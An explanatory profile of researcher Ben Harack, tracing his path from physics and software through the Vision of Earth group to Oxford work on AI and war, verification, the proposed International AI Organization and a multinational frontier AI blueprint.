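# Ben Harack: career, Oxford research and work on international AI governance

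## Who is Ben Harack, and what did he do before Oxford?

Ben Harack is a researcher from Saskatchewan, Canada, who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) could trigger a world war and how to prevent one. He is a doctoral student in international relations at the University of Oxford and the lead author of a 2025 report on how governments could check whether others are keeping an AI agreement. Any proposal for an AI treaty eventually has to address that question, so his work is also relevant outside his academic field.

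That field is AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements through which people steer the development and use of AI. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the largest and most capable general-purpose models of the day. The 2025 report is about verification, which is how one party to an agreement finds out whether another is keeping it. Harack came to AI governance through physics, software engineering and about ten years of volunteer writing on energy, cities and world government.

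### Physics and software

Harack comes from rural Saskatchewan. He took degrees in computer science, mathematics, physics and psychology at the University of Regina, then a master's in physics at McGill University in Montreal, according to Vision of Earth's *Who are we?*. His University of Oxford profile, *Ben Harack*, lists honours work on parallel computing, in which many processors work on parts of one problem at the same time, and on nuclear physics, as well as a master's thesis on the physics of semiconductors, materials such as silicon that are used to make computer chips.

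He then spent a decade in Silicon Valley as a software engineer and engineering manager. Among other projects, he worked on the Human Diagnosis Project, an effort by doctors around the world to build an open system that maps the steps to help any patient. The same team biographies place him in the San Francisco Bay Area and mention a paper he wrote with friends in 2017, so he was still an engineer in California in 2017 or later. He continued to work on public questions alongside his job.

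### Vision of Earth

Most of that work appeared under the name Vision of Earth, a volunteer group that Harack founded with Kyle Laskowski, another physics graduate from Regina. In *Before Vision of Earth Existed*, Harack traced the group back to 2007, when he and several friends were grateful to live in a rich country but dissatisfied with where it was heading. He had wrestled with ideas of personal and social change for years, and he decided to write them down in an essay. One friend found a domain name, another lent server space, and the essay became a website. The members live in different parts of North America and cover the costs with help from supporters. The group's stated aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and thrives, and its writing rules forbid ignoring contrary data.

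*Conscientious Future*, a very general essay that Harack wrote as a young man and that the group dates to 2008, objected that manufacturers compete on price without accounting for the harm their materials do to people and the natural world. His remedy was mostly a way of thinking. He argued that nobody can design the whole future at once, so people should first agree on a few broad concepts, such as what they mean by sustainability or good government, and then apply these to particular situations with help from experts and the public. Because he thought demands for fast change would meet resistance, he preferred steady steps, each as large as people can manage, and he compared the existing system to a scaffold from which to build the next one. He also warned that people who only ever compromise never reach their goal.

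He named no institution he would change, and he offered little for cases where people cannot agree on the concepts. He acknowledged these limits, calling the whole procedure an idealisation. But he kept his preference for working through existing institutions, and it appears again in the group's most ambitious paper nine years later.

Saskatchewan is a leading producer of uranium, and in October 2008 the provincial government set up the Uranium Development Partnership, a twelve-member committee, to find out which parts of the nuclear industry would be profitable there. The committee published its report on 3 April 2009, and its many recommendations included developing nuclear energy for the province's electricity supply. Harack, Laskowski and a third member of the group, Jeff Cliff, responded in Vision of Earth's *Critique of Saskatchewan's UDP Report*.

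They criticized the committee for looking at what would be profitable and skimping on nearly everything else, though they did not reject nuclear power. The committee had also endorsed a set of national proposals that included looser limits on foreign ownership, and they pointed out that one of its twelve members ran the Canadian arm of AREVA, a French company with large uranium interests in the province. Bruce Power, a nuclear operator, estimated that a 1.2-gigawatt plant would need about a tenth of the flow of the North or South Saskatchewan River for cooling. The three authors warned that the plant might have to shut down in a drought or heat wave to spare the river. A new plant at most of the possible sites would also require a major grid upgrade costing roughly $1 billion, which they expected the public to pay for. They suspected that a northern site made sense only for powering the oil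 sands industry, since the reactor would be far from the cities that needed electricity.

Their best point was about wind. Wind power had grown from less than 1% of the province's energy mix to 5% in five years, yet the committee forecast that it would still be at 5% thirty years later. The committee also criticized wind for needing many separate generating units to provide a steady supply, but did not criticize natural gas for the same need. The authors' case for their own alternative was weaker. They argued that wind could provide steady power if the province built more turbines than it needed, spread them over a wide area and stored energy, for instance as compressed air in caverns. They did not estimate the cost of any of this, although they had criticized the committee for leaving out the cost of cooling towers.

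In its response to the committee, the Government of Saskatchewan told SaskPower, the publicly owned electricity company, to keep nuclear power among its options for the years after 2020.

Meanwhile, the Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan was holding its own inquiry, and asked all witnesses how the government could best meet the province's growing energy needs in a safe, reliable, affordable and environmentally sustainable way. Members of Vision of Earth attended several sessions in 2009 and testified on 27 January 2010. According to the group's *Saskatchewan's Energy Future*, they had 15 minutes to speak and up to 45 minutes of questions, the same as every other witness except SaskPower. The Assembly's official index to the transcripts lists Harack, Laskowski and Mark Cazakoff as the presenters.

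Between 6 and 20 November 2010, going by the dates on the Vision of Earth website, Harack published eight articles on nuclear fusion, along with pieces on feed-in tariffs (guaranteed prices for renewable electricity) and an interview with a wind power advocate. His energy articles often start from a word or claim that people repeat without much thought. One is about "baseload", the usual name for power from plants that run around the clock. Harack argued that people actually want reliable power, which is different because large coal and nuclear plants also stop, some of them for several percent of their lifetimes. A grid that relied only on such plants would need spare ones or suffer occasional blackouts.

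In another article he worked through the opposite case, an unreliable power source backed up by a reliable one. In his example, the province keeps 150 megawatts of hydroelectric capacity ready to cover the Centennial Wind Farm whenever the wind drops. Over a year, about 42.4% of the energy would come from wind and 57.6% from water. The reservoir must hold enough water to last through a calm spell of perhaps several days. Otherwise, the power has to come from a neighbouring grid or natural gas.

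He was more cautious about whether nuclear power leads to nuclear weapons spreading to new owners, and gave arguments for both answers. Building a nuclear weapon requires understanding the basics of nuclear energy, which counts against the industry, but that knowledge is already widespread, and Harack thought the real question was what people choose to do with it. *Nuclear Power*, an unsigned Vision of Earth page, dismisses two extreme views, that nuclear material doesn't even need a security guard and that even mining uranium is too great a risk. It says that managing the danger essentially means keeping trustworthy accounts of the material a plant takes in, uses up, produces and sends out. It is harder for an outsider to tell whether such accounts are honest, a problem Harack took up years later for AI.

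The group's next large project was an entry in Morph My City, a 2012 competition to redesign part of Regina. The group reached the final and presented its plan at that year's National Infrastructure Summit. It then published the full report, *Transforming Regina*, which looks ahead to 2040 and which the members meant to be useful to other North American cities too.

In 2014 the members began a broad study of existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple civilisation, and started to concentrate on how nations could coordinate better. This was the main change in Harack's interests before Oxford. A province can decide for itself whether to build a reactor or a wind farm, but no single government can deal with most existential risks.

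### "Ruling Ourselves"

In November 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Stockholm organisation concerned with major threats to humanity, launched the New Shape Prize, which offered $5 million for better models of global governance. Kyle Evanoff of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reported that it drew 2,702 entries. Harack led a team of Regina graduates who spent nearly a year on their entry, *Ruling Ourselves: The deliberate evolution of global cooperation and governance*.

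The Vision of Earth team ruled out a "sovereign global government", a legal authority over all countries that no country can veto, for the near future because every nation would have to give up sovereignty on an unprecedented scale. They still thought that better global governance was possible. *Ruling ourselves*, the summary that the group published, describes the main limit on cooperation as too little trust between nations and a lack of similar priorities. Existing forms of governance are good enough to express whatever willingness to cooperate there is, so a cleverer world constitution would achieve little by itself.

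The team concluded from this diagnosis that two kinds of work were needed. One is to develop and modify international institutions step by step, because a changing world will keep needing different ones. The other, which they considered the central challenge, is to build trust between nations and bring their goals closer together. Co-author Steven Kuski said in Vision of Earth's press release, *University of Regina graduates envision global governance that works*, that most rival ideas could not be put into practice today because they assume nations are willing to cooperate far more than they have so far. Harack said that writers who describe how much progress is possible risk being called naive, while those who dwell on the problems may be told they lack vision.

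This diagnosis is persuasive, and it explains why so many blueprints for world government were never carried out. The team said that progress would be slow and that no single fix would work. But some of the dangers that worried them come from new technology, and a method that takes decades is of limited use against a danger that arrives in ten years. The method is also somewhat circular, since the team thought that institutions work badly because trust is missing, but nations learn to trust one another partly through institutions that work. Small steps are one way around this problem, if each step earns a little of the trust that the next one requires. This would be a reason to support gradual reform even for people who want faster change.

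Sources disagree about how many semifinalists the contest had. The group said in the press release that the paper was one of 100, only ten of them from North America, but in its website announcement it said one of twenty. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign organisation that sent someone to the award ceremony, put the number of semifinalists at around 60 and the finalists at 14. The Global Challenges Foundation's *New Shape Prize Library* lists *Ruling Ourselves* among about 60 shortlisted entries, which best fits the Democracy Without Borders count, though the foundation may have narrowed the field in several rounds. Even if there were 100 semifinalists, the paper was in the top 4% of entries, but it was not one of the three that received an award.

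The press release is dated 21 May without a year, but it must be from 2018. In it, the group said that Harack and Kuski were about to attend the prize's closing event in Stockholm on 27–29 May. In the International Environment Forum's *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, one of the winning teams dates its award to May 2018.

### Why he turned to AI

The group was already worried about AI by about this time. In an unsigned page on why the world needs global governance, from 2017 or later, Vision of Earth sorted existential risks by how much coordination they require. At one end are "best-shot" risks, where a single country, organisation or person with the means and the will can save everyone. An asteroid heading for Earth would be one if a country had a rocket able to deflect it. At the other end are "weakest-link" risks, where every country may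 have to act and one failure is enough for catastrophe.

The distinction comes from economics, and the group credited it to a 1983 article by Jack Hirshleifer and a 2005 one by Scott Barrett. Hirshleifer was writing about public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Everyone's protection equals the largest single contribution if the good is best-shot, and the smallest if it is weakest-link. If ten villages on a low island each build a stretch of sea wall, the island floods when the water rises above the lowest stretch, so the other nine villages gain nothing by building higher. They do better to help the tenth village or make sure it does its share.

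The group named engineered diseases, nanotechnology and an out-of-control artificial intelligence "with ill-intent" among the new dangers from technology. It did not say where AI belongs on the scale. AI would sit near the weakest-link end if any one developer could lose control of a sufficiently powerful system, however careful the others were. Every government would then have a reason to care what the least careful government allowed. The phrase "with ill-intent" now seems too narrow, because a system could do great harm while pursuing a goal that nobody would call malicious.

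Harack eventually left software to study AI and international relations full time. His University of Oxford profile gives two main reasons, which became clearer to him over time. One is that AI will probably become extraordinarily difficult to control as it grows more powerful. The other is that an unchecked pursuit of transformative technologies such as AI could upend the global order and might even set off a nuclear war.

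## What does he study at Oxford, and what is his position there?

After leaving software, Harack went to St John's College, Oxford, where he is studying for a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in international relations. He is also a DPhil Affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a research group at the university. His profile at Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, *Benjamin Harack*, lists both positions.

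In 2025 Harack wrote on his social media profile that he was finishing the doctorate, and in July 2026 the University of Oxford still listed him as a student. There is no clear public sign that he has since submitted the thesis, graduated or taken a new post. The department's profile of him does not include a thesis title, start date or supervisor.

### The AI Governance Initiative

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) belongs to the Oxford Martin School, which runs research programmes on large practical problems, including reaching net-zero emissions and finding the metals needed for clean energy. AIGI's two directors are Robert Trager, a social scientist who works on international relations and the regulation of frontier AI, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. On its *About* page, AIGI describes itself as one of the few centres in the world that approach AI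 governance from both the technical and the policy side.

Its recent papers include one on taxes to soften the economic effects of very capable AI and another on building test environments to look for dangerous behaviour. The group also works directly with governments. It held an official preparatory meeting in New Delhi before the India AI Impact Summit of 2026, and researchers from the school told British members of parliament that the country cannot count on continued access to the most advanced AI systems. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) says that AIGI's affiliates hold senior roles at the European Union's AI Office and the British government's AI institute, and that AIGI's research shapes debates at the United Nations and in Washington. The second claim is much harder for an outsider to check.

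The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) listed fourteen DPhil Affiliates in April 2026, including Harack. The school calls AIGI a training hub for graduates, and the affiliates are part of this. They take their degrees in a university department, but not necessarily in politics. Ben Bucknall, another affiliate, is a doctoral student in engineering science. AIGI has separate titles for its postdoctoral researchers and managers, so a DPhil Affiliate is probably a student with a place in the group rather than a member of its staff.

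Many of the same people work with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an independent research organisation that began in Oxford. Trager co-directs AIGI and is GovAI's International Governance Lead, according to GovAI's *Team* page. AIGI also lists Ben Garfinkel, who runs GovAI, as a postdoctoral researcher. Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI and now works at Google DeepMind, is a visiting fellow at AIGI. Bucknall was a research scholar at GovAI until recently, according to *Benjamin Bucknall*, a profile by the AI safety training programme MATS.

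Harack's link to GovAI is his work with these people. His department lists publications he wrote with Garfinkel and Bucknall. The link dates from at least November 2022, when Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) thanked him for research assistance in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft that GovAI hosts. GovAI does not list him among its current staff or affiliates. Garfinkel's interests are close to Harack's. Garfinkel has studied the causes of war and wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis on how economic growth affects international security, according to GovAI's *Ben Garfinkel*.

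### How AI could start a war

Harack studies how AI could trigger a world war, a question with three parts. The first is how AI affects military power, which it may shift from one state to another faster than older technologies did. Power often shifts without a war, so the second is why states fight. The third is how they might avoid fighting. His Oxford profile describes his focus as negotiations that take place "in the shadow of violence". In such talks, each side compares every offer with what it thinks it could get by fighting, even if nobody makes a threat.

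In an interview with his department, *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project*, he said that the world could face a new Cold War if frontier AI remains in the hands of the United States and China. He said a world with two poles might have structural pressures pushing it toward militarization and even war. He is looking for structural dangers, which come from the situation states are in and would remain even if sensible people led all of them.

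He uses formal theory, quantitative analysis and process tracing. Formal theory means setting out the choices open to each side and what each would gain or lose, then working out what they would do. Quantitative analysis means looking for patterns across many cases. Process tracing means following the evidence through a single case, such as meeting minutes in date order, to find out whether a supposed cause led to the outcome.

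One of his Cold War topics seems well suited to process tracing. In the 1980s, scientists warned of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Harack asks whether this idea, which made nuclear war a danger to all of humanity, changed what the superpowers said and did. The answer would be useful for AI as some evidence of whether governments behave differently once they believe a technology could destroy everyone. It would be hard to establish, though, because much else changed in the same decade.

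He also studies how "social dilemmas" differ when survival is at stake. The best-known one is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet if both betray they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Now suppose that two states can either race to build a dangerous technology or hold back, and that neither would survive if both raced. A state that is sure its rival will race then does better to hold back, which is never so in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. This looks like good news, but it gives each state a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what. If both succeed too late, or both bluff too well, they get the disaster. (This is a textbook variation, known as the game of Chicken, and Harack's own analysis may differ.)

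He has also explored technology races with the project Modeling Cooperation. The group builds software and researches how AI competition unfolds, and its main product is the platform for Intelligence Rising, a series of simulation workshops for people in government, industry and universities, according to Modeling Cooperation's *Modeling AI competition dynamics for better governance*. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states that can gain speed by giving up safety. They found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. An AI race would be of this kind if a slight advantage in AI turned out to matter a great deal in war.

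### Why rational states fight

The first topic on Harack's department profile is an extension of the bargaining model of war, whose standard version comes from the political scientist James Fearon. He wants to use the extended model to examine whether AI could trigger a war between great powers and whether rational states could find a peaceful alternative.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two rational governments would ever fight, given how destructive war is. He set aside wars caused by irrational leaders and wars caused by leaders who enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer, although he thought the second kind very important in practice. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that outcome in advance and avoiding the fighting. So an explanation of a war must show why a government could not get a better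 result by negotiating, as well as why it expected to gain from fighting.

Several familiar explanations fail this test. The absence of a world government to stop states from using force does not explain why they would choose war when a less harmful method is available. The usual account of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before it becomes too strong, leaves the same question open. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, and Fearon asked what stops it from offering its rival concessions to prevent the attack.

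He found two good answers. The first is private information. A government knows more than its rivals about its own army and willingness to fight, and it has a reason to exaggerate or hide what it knows to get a better deal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, one of Fearon's cases, many Russians had a very low opinion of the Japanese military. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, suggested that Japan's own secrecy might have been part of the reason. The second answer is the commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a certain deal to war but fail to reach it because one of them would later have an incentive to break it.

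Fearon also considered disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing because states can usually compensate each other in other ways. Powell (2006) argued that these disputes are really commitment problems too.

### A worked example

The following numbers illustrate the theory and do not come from a model of Harack's. States A and B dispute a prize worth 100. Each would win a war with probability 0.5, the winner would take everything, and the war would cost each side 10. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each state, so each prefers any deal that gives it more than 40. B gets more than 40 only if A gets less than 60, so both prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60 to war. This range is 20 wide because avoiding war saves the two states a combined 20.

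Now suppose both know that A will soon have AI that raises its chance of winning to 0.8. War will then be worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to A, so A will accept no less than 70, leaving B at most 30. B can expect 40 if it fights today, so it does better to attack now, although it has only an even chance of winning.

A would like to prevent this. It could promise to take only 55 later and leave 45 for B, which would be better for both than fighting now. But once A had the AI, it could get 70 by force, so it would be tempted to demand more, and no one could hold it to the promise. B can foresee this. Fearon concluded that preventive war between rational states comes from this inability to make a binding promise, and that a change in power alone is not enough.

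A could try to pay B in advance. Suppose the prize yields 100 every year, a war would settle who owns it for good, and A becomes stronger in the second year. If only two years matter, fighting now is worth 90 to B, which is half of 200 minus the cost of the war. A can beat that by handing over most of the first year's 100. If four years matter, fighting now is worth 190 to B. A can offer all 100 in the first year, but it could win 230 of the remaining 300 by force after that, so B can expect at most 70 more. B attacks because the total of 170 is less than 190. A payment today makes up for less of B's future weakness the longer that weakness will last.

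How much the two sides would lose by fighting matters just as much. In the original example, AI moves the terms of a deal by 30, and the two sides would lose 20 in total by fighting. If each lost 20 instead of 10, fighting now would be worth only 30 to B, while A would later settle for 60 and could leave B up to 40, so peace would be possible again. The commitment problem leads to war only if the shift in power is larger than the combined losses from fighting. Since a nuclear war would destroy more than almost any prize is worth, nuclear powers should tolerate even a large shift. This is a reason for hope, but it has limits. Sabotage or a small strike does much less damage than all-out war, at least if it does not escalate. And a state that expects a rival's AI to make its own nuclear weapons useless may think its survival is at risk whether or not it fights.

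### Does the theory fit AI?

Several writers have applied this reasoning to AI. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argued that if a country on the way to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could guarantee that it would share the resulting wealth and not trample on others, its rivals would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war. Without a credible guarantee, they may not trust it, and Delaney came away thinking that a war over AI was more likely than before. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine the temptation to fight to secure the advantages of advanced AI and the temptation to fight to deny them to a rival. State B in the example faces only the second.

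An obvious objection is that B would never know the numbers. A government can count a rival's missiles, but it cannot easily tell how much a new AI model would improve the rival's chances in a war. The most powerful systems may be secret, and even their owners may not know what they can do on a battlefield. The shift in power might be small or never happen. It seems strange to explain a war by a change that neither side can observe or predict.

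Patell and Guest (2026) reply in *Demonstrating Restraint* that even if AI never allows the United States to shift the balance of power dramatically, the risk that its adversaries take extreme preventive action may rise if they see American AI as a severe enough threat. Their decision depends on what they believe. In the worked example, suppose B is unsure whether the shift will happen and expects the best terms A would accept in either case, which are 60 without the shift and 30 with it. B then prefers to fight now if it thinks the shift is more than two-thirds likely. If B expects only the middle of the range, which is 50 without the shift and 20 with it, it prefers to fight now if it thinks the shift is more than one-third likely.

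The reply works, but uncertainty can also keep the peace, since a government that doubts the shift has less reason to attack. Erik Gartzke had already argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The model can therefore show which situations are dangerous and what would make them safer, but it is poor at predicting a war over AI.

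If beliefs are part of the danger, better information should help, which is one reason Harack is interested in verification. Delaney also recommends more openness about what frontier AI can do, but warns that it could backfire, because a government that learns how far ahead its rival is may become more worried and more willing to attack.

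## What international arrangements for AI has he helped to propose, and with whom?

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed that states set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries according to how well they regulate AI. Certified countries could then refuse to trade AI goods with uncertified ones. Harack is the second of the paper's twelve authors and one of its three corresponding authors.

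Although Harack studies how AI could start a war, the plan covers only civilian AI, meaning everything except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as war or spying. The authors' reasons were that private companies were ahead of governments in building AI, and that states already regulate several civilian industries together, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. They also hoped that regulating civilian AI would teach regulators monitoring techniques that could later help with military systems.

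### How certification would work

The IAIO would first write minimum standards in consultation with national regulators, companies and academics, and each member state would put them into its own law. In the proposal's sketch, a national regulator would license the training of any model that takes more than, for example, 10²⁴ computing operations. It would also license the companies that train large models and any data centre with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. Licensed data centres would have to turn away unlicensed companies, so a developer who ignored the rules would struggle to find enough computing power inside the country.

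The IAIO would then check whether the state's law matches the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them. It would leave oversight of the companies to that regulator unless the state asked for help. Harack and his co-authors expected smaller and poorer countries to ask, because using the IAIO's inspectors would cost less than building their own agency.

States would value the certificate because it affects their trade. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. For instance, they would ban a car if a company in an uncertified country had trained its software, even if the car was assembled in a certified country. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

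Harack's slides *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (2024) distinguish a basic form of enforcement from a strong one. In the basic form, each country chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong form, a country must write the restrictions into its law before it can get a certificate. States usually find it hard to punish a rule-breaker because each would rather leave the cost and trouble to the others. Under the strong form, the punishment would happen automatically, and states would have to organise themselves to prevent it.

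The IAIO's design is based on three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) does the same for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering. ICAO audits how well each country oversees aviation but does not ground planes itself. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Ports can likewise detain ships from countries that neglect IMO rules. FATF also examines whether a government carries out the laws it has passed, which the IAIO would need to do as well.

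Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is good evidence that states change their laws under such pressure, but it does not show whether criminals now launder less money, which they acknowledge is hard to measure. They also report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, though much of that improvement must have come from better aircraft. AI also differs from cars and ships, which customs officers can stop, because a model can cross a border as a download. Trager and colleagues expected that export controls would have to evolve to deal with software.

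### Could inspectors leak the secrets?

A more serious objection is that an international body might spread the technology it is supposed to control. Its staff could learn how the best laboratories train their models, and some governments might join mainly to find out. Even setting a standard can require secret knowledge. If a laboratory found an algorithm that made training ten times as efficient, a model that used to need 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²³, so the licensing threshold should fall too. The IAIO would have to know about the advance to lower the threshold, and every rival could infer from the sudden change that somebody had made one, though not how.

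Harack and his co-authors' main answer is that national regulators would do the inspecting, so most secrets would stay within each country. They add that some standards, such as a test of whether a system will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack, require little secret knowledge. For the harder cases, they use the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. After the Gulf War revealed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to accept material from national intelligence services and let only a few of its staff see it. A state could also recommend an AI standard to the IAIO without giving the technical reason, although other states might then find the recommendation less convincing. Harack and his co-authors concluded that these measures would reduce the problem without fully solving it.

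This is a reasonable answer, but a government that wants its own companies to win has a motive to inspect them leniently, and the IAIO would find that hard to detect because it would never inspect those companies itself. The threat of exclusion also puts the most pressure on small countries. If the United States lost its certificate, few governments could manage without American AI. Trager and colleagues warned that the departure of a few large markets could weaken the strong form of the regime or end it.

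### What became of the idea

The IAIO has not been created. The authors wanted the global AI summit planned for late 2023 to start a process that would settle the organisation's structure within six months. They noted that 52 governments took about a month in 1944 to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary for GovAI by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggested that a few major players could begin. The 2023 summit instead produced a general declaration in favour of cooperation, and the next one, in Seoul, produced voluntary safety commitments by companies.

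The plan also assumed that the leading AI states would soon have regulators for an international body to work with, and that other countries would copy them. The AI rules that governments have since drawn up often exclude the military, as the plan did. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports recurring exemptions for defence and national security across its sample, with the clearest in the EU's AI Act.

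Researchers still cite the proposal, but other designs compete with it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites both the certification paper and a 2024 study by the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance of how the IAEA's verification tools could apply to AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues for certifying AI systems themselves, through networks that already accredit private testing and certification firms. This is easier to start, since a company can seek a certificate without waiting for its government. However, it does less about developers who never apply, whom a jurisdictional scheme is meant to reach.

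### What rivals could work on together

A certification scheme needs the United States and China to agree on at least some minimum rules. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) has the smaller aim of finding safety research that rivals could share without endangering themselves. Harack is the fifth of 22 authors.

Their best historical example is a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared its basic design with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both sides gained from a lower risk of accidents, and the early locks were so simple that the Americans could explain them without revealing sensitive facts about their weapons.

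AI safety research is often harder to separate from the technology. The paper covers four risks of working on it with a rival. A joint project could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, or it could help the rival more than one's own side. It could expose other national secrets, for instance if researchers need to know how a power grid works to study whether AI could attack it. It could also let the rival plant a hidden flaw in a shared system.

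Harack and his co-authors judged two areas to be less risky than the others they examined. One is research on verification. Outsiders learn much less by confirming that a model learned from a dataset its developer has named than by working out for themselves what data went into it. A rival might still build a secret weakness into the checking tool and later use it to fake compliance, so they suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find the flaws.

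The other promising area is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a trained model from theft. These mostly record what both sides already know, so agreeing on them reveals little. Countries sometimes shape international standards to favour their own companies, but this problem is familiar and much less serious than helping a rival build a weapon.

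The authors were more worried about shared infrastructure and joint testing. A computing cluster built for safety research can also be used to train a harmful system. Testers need techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and those techniques may improve the rival's models too. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. The authors don't rule out cooperation in either area, and they think tests for bias or false statements would be safer to share than tests of cyberattack skills.

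The ranking covers only risk, not how much good each kind of cooperation would do, and some of the safest projects might achieve little. The case for cooperating on verification is stronger, because states are unlikely to trust an agreement they cannot check. Cooperation could also build on existing ties between the United States and China. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers since 2017, and in November 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have otherwise had little contact on AI.

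Harack co-authored two other 2025 papers on cooperation. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, with Blomquist, Siegel and others, deals with the kind of problem that Vision of Earth had explored through best-shot and weakest-link risks. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, with Velasco, Martinet and others, is about the international meetings for which the certification plan set out high hopes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* page lists a follow-up from July 2026.

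### A third developer of frontier AI

Even if the United States and China cooperated, other countries would depend on their decisions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) argues that mid-sized economies, which have real AI capabilities but are far behind both countries, should build frontier AI together. Charles Martinet of AIGI and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety centre, led the drafting. The 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited scientists. In his interview with Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, Harack said he was one of the main people who supported Martinet and helped with the writing throughout 2025.

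He described two bad options for a country. It can depend on American or Chinese AI, which gives the supplier power over it, or it can do without and let its economy and military fall behind. According to the memo, a supplier could copy sensitive data, hold back its best models or cut off access.

No mid-sized economy can easily escape this choice alone. In October 2025 the United States had AI chips equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, and China had 231,000. The other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The memo also projects what it would cost to stay at the frontier, in billions of US dollars:

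| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These costs are the reason for pooling. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the argument for the OECD's AI website, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Each country can pay for its own copies, since printing costs rise with the number of readers, but the cost of writing is the same however many people read the book. If ten countries split the cost of the projected 2028 training run equally, each would pay $660 million.

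But a frontier developer has to pay for more than one run, because it needs many experiments and a new model every few months. The projections may also be too low. Anthropic's chief executive had expected single runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times the memo's figure, and the authors warn that their method has significant limitations.

### Is the plan feasible?

The memo assumed that Europe would have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. If each chip is at least as powerful as an H100, together they would have over six times the 2025 computing power of the G7 countries outside the United States.

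In the memo, Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's commitments to AI computing at more than €20 billion, but they expect a single leading cluster to cost roughly that much in 2028. The partnership could spread its training over several sites, though they concede that chips work somewhat better in one place. On these numbers, mid-sized economies could probably train a very good model together, but, as the authors also expected, these economies would have to spend far more to keep up with the leaders for long.

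They would also have to buy most of their chips from American companies. A partnership that owned its models could still lose access to the hardware for its next model. The authors say avoiding this would require a parallel investment in making chips. The project would therefore reduce dependence on the United States but not end it.

Harack and his co-authors put a lot of weight on talent. In the interview, Harack said that over 80% of top AI researchers come from mid-sized economies. The memo's figure is 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers who tag their Google Scholar profile with "machine learning", and it counts anyone who comes from or works in a country other than the United States and China. A French researcher who has spent twenty years in California counts, and so does an American at a Canadian university. The count also includes countries that are not mid-sized economies and countries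 that are unlikely to become members. The figure measures ties to countries outside the two AI powers and gives little indication of how many researchers would move, although a well-funded project with a public purpose might attract some of them.

Speed may be harder to secure than money or people. The memo's precedents include two successes, the European particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus, but also the fusion project ITER, which Bucknall, Harack and colleagues noted is nine years behind schedule. In AI, even a one-year delay would be serious. The memo therefore calls for a few core research sites and for managers who can make decisions without waiting for every government to agree.

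A cheaper alternative is to download models that other developers release for free. The authors reply that licences can restrict military use, and that governments will press companies to stop releasing models once they become dangerous enough. Their estimates of how far such models lag behind the best closed ones are inconsistent, at three months for certain abilities in one place and more than six months in another. If the gap stays small, the case for spending tens of billions to close it is weaker, at least for ordinary commercial uses. The case remains stronger for defence and other services that a country cannot risk losing.

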